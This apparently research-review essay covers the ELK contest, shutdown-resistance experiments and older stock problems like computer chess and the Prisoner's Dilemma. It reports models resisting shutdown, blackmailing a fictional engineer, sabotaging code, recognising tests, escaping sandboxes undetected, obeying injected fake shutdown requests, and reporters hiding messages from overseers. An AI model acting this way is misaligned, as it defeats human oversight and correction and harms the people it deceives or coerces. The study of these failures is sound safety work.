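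Several of the refutations assume that honest translation can take more work than imitating a person. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The AI tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. An honest translator needs the exact cell pattern of each object, but a simulator that imitates people needs only their rough rules about how objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the translator's description grows faster than the simulator's.

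The argument against consistency checks is weaker. Suppose a plan repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. People think this is harmless, but it has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The footage will show a safe diamond about half the time. People who consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely would split those cases evenly between the two, so the human simulator reports a 25% chance of each, and almost never both. Someone comparing many reports might notice that the two explanations exclude each other suspiciously often. A human simulator could learn to disguise the pattern, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

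### The contest and its results

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample published so far. Entrants did not have to solve the problem, only to make the breaker come up with a new counterexample. Ideas the Center already knew could win, but it reserved the top prize for ones it had not considered. It also told entrants that better data would probably not be enough, and that it was most interested in strategies that depended on the model's internal structure.

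In *Consider trying the ELK contest I am* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a member of the Center's board, explained that the contest was mainly a way to find people to hire. Karnofsky thought the worked rounds would help entrants, because a few successful examples make a task much easier. The experiments on worked examples suggest that this help can also reduce variety.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, the Center had received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered.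 The Center wrote that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

The results post sorts about 90% of the entries into groups. The table lists each group with its counterexample. The last column compares the groups with the strategies in the 2021 report, and some of these matches are debatable.

| Idea | Section of the results | Counterexample | Nearest strategy in the 2021 report |
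|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | Prizes | The reporter hides messages in its answers | None |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | Prizes | A tiny change inside the predictor can stand for a large change in the world | Partly: consistency checks |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter uses | Prizes | Knowing what people will believe can take less information than knowing the truth | Close: penalty for late steps |
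| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Prizes | The best compression may itself simulate a person | Partly: penalty for late steps |
| Change a fact inside the predictor and check that the reporter's other answers still make sense | Prizes | The reporter detects the change and simulates how a person would answer in that case | Partly: consistency checks |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Prizes | A predictor may adopt a new way of thinking that is easier to cover by simulation than by translation | None |
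| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons like a person | Prizes | The predictor describes a fictional situation that makes the model do useful calculations | None |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Honourable mentions | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the footage | None |
| Penalise reporters that would help to predict people's beliefs | Honourable mentions | The reporter scrambles its simulation so that nothing else can use it | Partly: penalty for working with many predictors |
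| Train on the judgements of increasingly careful people | Other | The reporter imitates a very careful person, who can still be fooled | Partly: AI assistants |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Other | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over | None |
| Hide parts of the input | Other | The simulator allows for what is missing | None |
| Reward answers that are useful to people | Other | A simulator's answers can help people predict the footage even better | None |
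| Train several reporters and require them to agree | Other | They may all be human simulators | Partly: an appendix on combining reporters |
| Use AI assistants to improve the training data | Other | The reporter imitates people who have assistants | Close: AI assistants |
| Add sensors or make them harder to fool | Other | The AI may fool those sensors too | Close: the report considers this and sets it aside |

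Many entrants suggested training another AI to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, hoping that true answers would help most. But the reporter could agree a code with the other AI and send the hidden messages in the first row through its answers to questions that people cannot check. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million different messages. Better versions restricted the wording of answers and required them to be consistent, so the reporter would have to hide its message in a complete and believable story. The Center was not sure that the reporter could always do this. It gave prizes to proposals that only this harder form of cheating could defeat, and honourable mentions to those that the simple code defeated.

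The second idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. In the example, a thief raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from theft to no theft, so the penalty should favour the translator. However, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case a small internal change, such as inserting the word "not", could represent a large change in the world.

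### Whether the worked strategies fixated entrants

The results post names 29 people or teams under six prize-winning ideas, counting Karnofsky, who was ineligible for a prize, twice. Sixteen of the 29 appear under the first idea in the table, which is to reward answers that are useful to another AI. No other idea has more than six names, though the list is incomplete. The 2021 report does not contain the first idea, so these entrants cannot have copied it from there. Seven of the table's 16 ideas have no counterpart in the report.

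This is weaker evidence against fixation than it looks, because under the rules a strategy that the Center had already refuted could not win. Entrants had a good reason to leave out such strategies even if they could think of little else. Excluding repeated ideas caused a similar difficulty in the experiment with watering devices.

Fixation on the problem frame is more plausible. Most of the groups assume that a reporter will read a predictor, and look for a reward or penalty that separates the translator from the simulator. Only a few change something else, such as the sensors or the predictor's own training. But the Center had asked for strategies of this kind, and entrants who followed its advice to win money were not showing an unnoticed bias.

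Some proposals from before the contest suggest that the rules had a large effect. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates four researchers' suggestions, which were to keep some sensors secret from the predictor, ask it about hypothetical sensors, run experiments to expose tampering, and look for plans that resemble visible tampering. These ideas concern evidence from the outside world. The Center then published counterexamples to them and required new entries to overcome those counterexamples, and the main prize-winning ideas concern the reporter and the predictor instead. Although four people who probably knew the report are not a control group, this change would be expected if entrants were responding to the rules.

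Another possibility is that the problem has few natural approaches. The two reporters differ in what they read, how much they compute, how their answers vary and what those answers reveal, and each difference suggests a strategy. Entrants also arrived at ideas that the Center had considered but left out of its report, so they could not have copied those ideas from it. They also had limited opportunity to copy one another, because the Center planned to release summaries of the entries only after the deadline.

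The Center and the entrants all started from the same description of the problem, which weakens this explanation. If that description leads people to think in terms of two reporters and the differences between them, they will converge whether or not other good approaches exist. Before the contest, the Center believed it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of strategies. Its later surprise could mean that the space is small, or that the report's description led everyone to the same part of it.

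The judges' categories may also exaggerate the clustering. The Center grouped proposals by the counterexample that defeated them, so different ideas with the same weakness ended up together. The largest group includes training the second AI to guess the predictor's state, to predict future footage, and to attack or defend sensors. Someone sorting by task could have counted three groups. The judges had already thought about many of these approaches, and may have been quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's entries. One entrant complained publicly that the judges had misclassified a proposal. The judge who replied admitted misremembering it, and came to see it as more promising than the versions that hidden messages could defeat. The Center did not publish all the entries, so outsiders cannot re-sort the full set.

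The rules and the sorting could explain much of the convergence without any fixation. The contest cannot show whether the worked strategies reduced variety, because no group of entrants received the problem without them. A proper test would give a randomly chosen half of the entrants only the vault story. The people sorting the entries would not know which half each entry came from.

The contest more clearly supports the claim that shared problems expose bad ideas early. Soon after the deadline, the Center found a specific objection to nearly every common type of proposal, and entrants could see which assumption they needed to challenge.

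### What later work kept

ELK soon became a reference point outside the Center. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* introduced it to a wider audience as a "technical report / contest / paradigm". Wentworth was still using it as an example in December 2024, when he described an imaginary newcomer, Alice, studying it.

The Alignment Research Center moved from proposing penalties to a more general mathematical question. After the contest it released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, and called this problem central to its approach to ELK. The goal was still to find out what a model knows, but the question can be stated without a vault or a camera. The new direction also resembles a suggestion in an appendix to the 2021 report to examine why a reporter's answers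 are consistent. A translator's answers should be consistent because the predictor represents the world coherently, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a convincing story. Christiano and colleagues had called this probably their most exciting approach, but could not yet say what a "reason" for consistency was.

The Alignment Research Center, which set the vault problem, questioned one of the problem's basic assumptions in another post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The 2021 report had inferred from the predictor's accuracy that it must know about the tampering, and the prize-winning strategies all relied on that inference. The post keeps the danger of tampering, with smiling people on camera in place of the diamond, but considers a predictor that foresees the footage correctly and still cannot tell whether the people are real or the sensors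 have been compromised. Even a perfectly honest reporter could not then say which was true.

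## Stock shutdown tests on language models

In 2015, Soares and colleagues could only reason about how an agent would treat its shutdown button. Ten years later, researchers could give a language model a task, announce that it would be shut down, and record what it did. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) cites ten earlier experimental papers on shutdown resistance and related failures of oversight, the oldest from December 2024. Its co-authors include Elliott Thornley, whose theorems about the button appear in an earlier section.

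Two scenarios from 2025 became reference points. In one, a shutdown message interrupts a model as it works through a set of maths problems. In the other, a model learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced. The first soon became a training exercise. In December 2025, a participant in a project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, spent a week trying to replicate it.

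### The maths-problem test

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research reported early results from a shutdown test in 2025 and published the full study in 2026. The figures here come from Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that their next request would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

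Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

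The highest figures are the least informative because they come from runs in which a person had asked for the maths and nobody had asked the model to accept shutdown. A model that kept going was not defying anyone's stated wishes. Grok 4's 72% is better evidence of a problem because the user in those runs had asked it to accept shutdown, but the figure comes from one model and one task.

### What clearer instructions changed

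In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda reran the scenario, starting with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the model could not tell which of two instructions mattered more. The shutdown message arrived with the third problem, before the model had submitted any answers, so complying meant failing the task.

They also used a stricter measure than Palisade, which had counted only successful interference. A model passed only if it immediately made the request that would trigger the shutdown, so one that stopped to save its answers first failed the test. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

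| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the way to comply is to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

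OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Full compliance over 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and full compliance over 500 runs with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that resistance might reappear with more runs or a modified scenario.

The instruction that produced full compliance both settled which order took priority and explained how to comply. The explanation was needed because the model had sometimes treated doing nothing as the right way to accept shutdown. Part of the original "resistance" was therefore confusion about procedure.

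Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In 33% of the runs where it failed to comply without a warning, this reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, the share rose to 89%, but failures were much rarer, so runs of this kind fell from about 31% to about 14% of all runs. One of the investigators compared Gemini's position to that of an escape room player who is told that picking up a key will end the game early. Most players would assume they were meant to get the key anyway.

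Palisade had tried its own clearer instructions, but some resistance to shutdown remained. Google DeepMind's team then tested Palisade's wording in its own version of the test, where it also worked less well than DeepMind's. The two groups could trace their disagreement to a few sentences in a prompt only because they had started from the same scenario.

The team concluded that the scenario was too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence of a drive for self-preservation, and that it pointed to accidents caused by unclear instructions. A reader replied that a survival drive was never the main concern. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is following the same logic as the coffee-fetching robot, and an explicit order outweighs that logic in only one case. Developers cannot write an order for every harmful shortcut a capable system might find useful.

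In the exchange, Nanda distinguished a goal that a user has just given a model from one that the model carries between contexts. Goals of the first kind are much less dangerous if a general instruction to respect shutdown reliably overrides them. The maths test cannot settle this because all its goals come from the user.

### The blackmail scenario

The email scenario was designed to put more pressure on the model. Anthropic first described it in the document it released with Claude 4. According to the passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model could read fictional emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible, also fictional, was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer.

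Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave each model a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails on its own. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. According to beSpacific's summary of the paper, models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders in at least some cases, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

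The researchers had closed off the harmless options and supplied compromising information about the one person who stood in the way. The result therefore shows that these models would sometimes cause harm under such pressure, but not how often a deployed model would meet such a situation or what it would do if it could object.

Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation here than in the maths test, because no one could reasonably interpret a business goal as a request for blackmail. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post also pointed out that some models in Anthropic's study appeared to resist even without a specific goal. Thorstad's objection that the experimental evidence is too limited also applies to this scenario.

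*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds four other kinds of failure to the earlier blackmail result: models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

### Turning recorded work into shutdown tests

Biyani and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on one invented situation. Their method, ShutdownMod, starts from a recording of an AI agent at work. It cuts the recording at a chosen point, inserts a shutdown request and prompts the model being tested to respond as if the work were its own. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from a trusted operator. The researchers count a response as non-compliant if the model postpones or refuses the shutdown or tries to carry on with the task.

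The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line), and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The planned total was 63,000 tests, using 50 recordings from each of the three sources, six wordings of the request, ten places to interrupt and seven models.

The first four columns of figures below give the percentage of non-compliant responses. The last column shows how many times, out of 32, a model without a signature check stopped because of a fake request hidden in a file or query result.

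| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | <0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
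| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Most of these rates are far below those in the maths test. The signature check accounts for part of the difference, since a model that cannot verify a request has good reason to doubt it. Fable 5 never resisted on Terminal-Bench when it could check, but carried on 23% of the time when it could not. It was also one of the hardest models to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted and obeyed most of the fake requests. A test that measured only resistance would rank Gemini above Fable in the runs without a check, although an attacker could stop Gemini much more easily.

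Doubt about whether the request was genuine does not fully explain non-compliance, because in 61% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses the model had already received confirmation that it was. The reasons some models gave were that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

The scoring is also imprecise. About 18% of the labelled non-compliant responses on SWE-chat agreed to stop but used the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. The scoring can also miss failures to stop, because a response that neither stops nor does any work counts as no decision. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave such responses in 20% of its Terminal-Bench tests and clearly stopped in only about 72% of them.

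### How much depends on the setup

The ShutdownMod results show what a researcher could have missed by testing only one scenario. The table gives Qwen's and DeepSeek's non-compliance rates for two of the six wordings. One was a plain order to stop, and the other announced an emergency that needed the computing resources.

| Setting and wording | Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, plain order | 3.5% | 8.0% |
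| Terminal-Bench, emergency | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| SWE-chat, plain order | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| SWE-chat, emergency | 5.6% | 3.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek looks worse under the plain order, and Qwen looks three times worse under the emergency. Qwen's own pattern reverses between Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. Resistance also varied with when the interruption came. Qwen resisted 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of the Terminal-Bench recordings and 2.9% in the last tenth, while on SWE-bench the models together resisted more often towards the end. Biyani and colleagues caution that the two settings also differ in how models reply and how the researchers score them, so the task itself may not cause these differences.

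The maths test has one task and interrupts it early. Anyone who generalized from it, in either direction, would have relied on choices that its designers had to make and probably did not expect to matter so much. This resembles fixation on a frame. The scenario's wording and timing are incidental, but a reader can easily carry them over into a belief about language models in general.

The researchers themselves show little sign of this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied the instructions and the timing within months, and ShutdownMod varies both systematically. But ShutdownMod is itself limited to software work and goals given in the prompt, and it tests only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. A model that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score, although it would fail Thornley's version of the shutdown problem. Biyani and colleagues point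 this out and suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, as Schlatter and colleagues did, so the omission is deliberate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. A stock scenario could make recognition more likely, because published descriptions of it can end up in later models' training data. Biyani and colleagues give this as a reason for building tests from fresh recordings.

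Models commonly recognize that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Considering the possibility of being evaluated is weaker than being sure of it, and neither result comes from a stock shutdown scenario.

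Neither 凤凰网's account nor the abstract of the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), links recognition to familiar scenarios. Other evidence suggests that models can recognise a test without being familiar with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro suspected a trick in the maths test when the test was still new. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* used 297 scenarios, and every model tested could reliably tell them from records of real use when asked to. Models may be noticing that a situation is contrived. To measure what familiarity adds, researchers would have to compare a published scenario with an equally artificial one that no model has seen.

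Fresh recordings also reduce artificiality, but only partly. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average for the real developer sessions rose from 0.43 before the shutdown request to 0.79 after it, so the request itself made the sessions look much more like tests. The two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the request. However, the judges' estimates were high in general, averaging 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. By that standard, the altered sessions looked about as real as genuine ones. The models under test may have produced different estimates.

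Much less is known about how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether this belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

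A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. It may be on its best behaviour, but treating the test as an escape room made Gemini less likely to accept shutdown. Suspicion can also be mistaken. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. That advice also answers the objection to the blackmail result that the models probably knew the emails were fictional.

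### Comparing models over time

Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72% of the time in the maths test when instructed to comply. Its successor, Grok 4.6, resisted at most 0.4% of the time in ShutdownMod with the signature check and at most 7.3% without it. The task, wording and scoring all changed along with the model, so measuring how much of the drop is due to the model would require running both versions on the same test.

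The main argument for keeping a stock scenario is that a fixed test lets developers see whether a new model is worse than the last one, and whether a change in training has helped. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on monitoring show the value of comparing results over time. 凤凰网 reports that in the institute's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The 45% figure would be hard to interpret on its own, but the increase over earlier models is a clear warning.

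Comparing two models' scores on the same shutdown test can mislead if one model recognises the test more often than the other. Suppose a model resists shutdown 20% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If its successor resists at the same rates in each situation but suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The measured rate would fall ninefold even though the successor is just as likely to resist a shutdown it thinks is real.

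ShutdownMod partly solves this problem because it fixes the procedure and the six requests but lets researchers replace the recordings. New recordings may be easier or harder than the old ones, so each change risks making results hard to compare over time. To address this, researchers could run at least one generation of models on both sets. If a model resisted much less on the old set, the difference would also give a first estimate of how much familiarity matters.

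## Chess and the Prisoner's Dilemma in earlier fields

The alignment toy problems described so far are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects, but two older fields have had stock problems since about 1950. AI had chess, and the study of cooperation had the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both problems led to a great deal of work, and critics complained that both drew attention away from better questions.

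### How chess became a standard problem

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, and he called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. Fruit flies were easy to keep in a laboratory, and their popularity favoured research on how traits are inherited over research on how embryos develop. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argues that chess shaped AI in a similar way.

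The first researchers wanted a problem on which to study machine intelligence and "somehow, they backed into chess", as the tournament organiser Monty Newborn recalls in *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (Computer History Museum, 2013). In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that a program could either examine every move to a fixed depth or follow a few promising moves further. Shannon preferred the second approach, which is closer to how people play, but worked out only the first in detail.

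That first approach uses a procedure called minimax. Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two replies to A, leading to positions the program scores as +5 and −2 for White. The two replies to B lead to scores of +1 and 0. The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so it values A at −2 and B at 0, and plays B. A real program does this for far more positions, several moves deep.

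### Why deep search won

Minimax was easy to program, and it played better on faster computers without any new ideas. A shortcut from the late 1950s let programs skip branches that could not affect the result. By 1976 a complete chess program could fit in 1,024 bytes of memory, so hobbyists could experiment too.

Chess also had numerical ratings, tournaments and rules for settling disputes, all of which could be used to measure the progress of computer programs. Researchers working on language or reasoning had nothing comparable. Ensmenger thinks this mattered most in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding and the field needed visible successes. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won early computer championships, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. In 1980 a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion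 narrowed the goal further. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second.

### What computer chess left out

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped make chess central to AI in the 1950s, wanted programs to find good moves by simulating human thought. Tournament programmers soon dropped that aim. Meanwhile, research on human players suggested that they rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. This kind of recognition misled the experts in the chess experiments described earlier.

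John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known complaint in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for the journal *Science*. McCarthy compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent decades breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned something, but mostly they would have "very fast fruit flies". The review names three abilities that programs would need for harder problems:

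- **Selecting moves.** Early programs examined only the more promising moves, but programmers gave this up in about 1969.
- **Using analogies.** An early Soviet program rejected moves that resembled ones it had already found to be bad in a similar position. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
- **Dividing up the board.** People analyse the two sides of a board partly separately. McCarthy thought they would play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, where search programs could not look far ahead.

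Other critics objected to studying games at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI should study how machines interact with the physical world. The Computer History Museum links the early interest in games to a philosophical tradition that ranked logic above bodily, emotional and social intelligence.

Much of the focus on tournaments, which McCarthy called a "fixation", looks more like a response to incentives. Programmers knew about selective search but dropped it because it sometimes discarded the best move, and their programs won more games without it. The assumption that skill at chess indicates general intelligence is a better candidate for fixation. According to Ensmenger, people in computing took it for granted, and many of them were chess players. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the claims of AI research and mocked its chess programs, researchers arranged for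 him to play one. He lost, and they used the result to deflect his criticism, although his wider argument did not depend on how well he played.

McCarthy did not want to abandon chess. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), he had already proposed new kinds of contest that would be more useful to science. The 1997 review suggests strict limits on computing power, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by finding better methods.

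### What game-playing contributed later

Ensmenger's claim that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, had no "second act" is now out of date, as is his statement that the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks trained on human games and games against itself, beat one of the world's best Go players. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's methods to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to prove theorems. Kasparov wrote after AlphaZero's success that machine dominance had not ended chess's role as "a laboratory of cognition".

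AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. It needed fewer because its network picked out the promising moves. This selective search is much closer to the approach Shannon preferred than to the one that dominated tournaments, and it restores the first ability on McCarthy's list.

These successes are stronger evidence for using games as test problems than for using tournament chess in particular. The breakthrough came in Go, which has too many possible moves for deep search to work well. Important earlier programs that learned from their own games played draughts and backgammon. If the field had spread its effort over several games, it might have developed learning systems sooner. But AlphaZero needed computing power and training methods that nobody had in the 1970s. The selective programs of that time lost to minimax programs, and researchers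 who had persisted with them might have made little progress for decades.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in about 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, the first number in each cell goes to player X and the second to player Y:

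| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, which makes many strategies possible.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he describes the contest as "much like a computer chess tournament". The first tournament had 14 entries, along with a program that chose at random. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

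Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, for which *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports 62 entrants. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and it won again. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy avoids defecting first, responds quickly to defection, forgives, and is easy for others to understand. He recommended much the same approach to national leaders, including in arms control.

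In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code, which contains 63 strategies. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original tournament, won 31%. A different set of random numbers could therefore easily have produced another winner in the original.

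The entrants' knowledge of the first tournament had helped tit for tat. Knight and colleagues note that many entrants designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with programs like it. As a result, players cooperated 75% of the time on average, which suited tit for tat very well. In a much more varied tournament of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but finished only 16th. Most of the programs above it had learned their strategies through automated training. Borufsen's program also beat tit for tat when the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random to simulate mistakes.

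The second tournament therefore resembles an experiment with a worked example, except that copying the example made the example look better. The copying was probably deliberate, because an entrant who expected to meet many programs like tit for tat had good reason to submit one that would cooperate with them. "Fixation" better describes later readers if they took tit for tat's success in these conditions as proof that it was the best strategy in general.

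### Strategies that force an unequal split

In 2012 William Press, a computational scientist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson described a group of strategies that surprised specialists. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* shows that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. If X's average is s<sub>X</sub> and Y's is s<sub>Y</sub>, X can choose suitable numbers α, β and γ and enforce

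αs<sub>X</sub> + βs<sub>Y</sub> + γ = 0

Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. They need to remember only the previous round. One use is to fix the opponent's average score anywhere between 1 and 3. Another is extortion, in which X takes a larger share of everything above 1, the payoff when both defect. To get three times Y's share, X can use these probabilities:

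| Previous round | X's chance of cooperating next | Change from X's previous move | X's payoff above 1, minus three times Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After both players cooperate, for example, X's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. Over a long game X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column must average zero as well. This means that

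s<sub>X</sub> − 1 = 3(s<sub>Y</sub> − 1)

Y can choose how often each row occurs but cannot change the relation. If Y always defects, both players get 1. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73. Y would earn 3 if both players always cooperated, but cannot reach that score while X keeps to this strategy.

Tit for tat belongs to the same family, but its factor is 1 instead of 3, so it enforces equal scores. Press and Dyson remark that someone who knew only tit for tat might have assumed that any strategy linking the two scores had to be fair.

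### Missed for decades, or still productive?

Press and Dyson's discovery came about 60 years after the invention of the game and 30 years after Axelrod's tournaments. It used standard algebra and a class of strategies that researchers had already studied. In 1997, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had described some of the strategies Press and Dyson found, those that fix an opponent's score, but the two were not aware of any earlier work on the family. Both came from outside the field. According to Edge's 2012 introduction to the paper, Dyson said, "I don't really understand game theory, I just did the math", and gave Press most of the credit.

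This fits the idea that researchers had become fixated on a few strategies and on one way of comparing them. A tournament ranks programs by their average score against many others. Extortion is unlikely to stand out in such a ranking, because an extortioner does badly against opponents that refuse to give in, and two extortioners score only 1 each against each other. Researchers looking for winners had little reason to ask what one player could force on another. Knight and colleagues also complain that many studies tested new strategies against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents.

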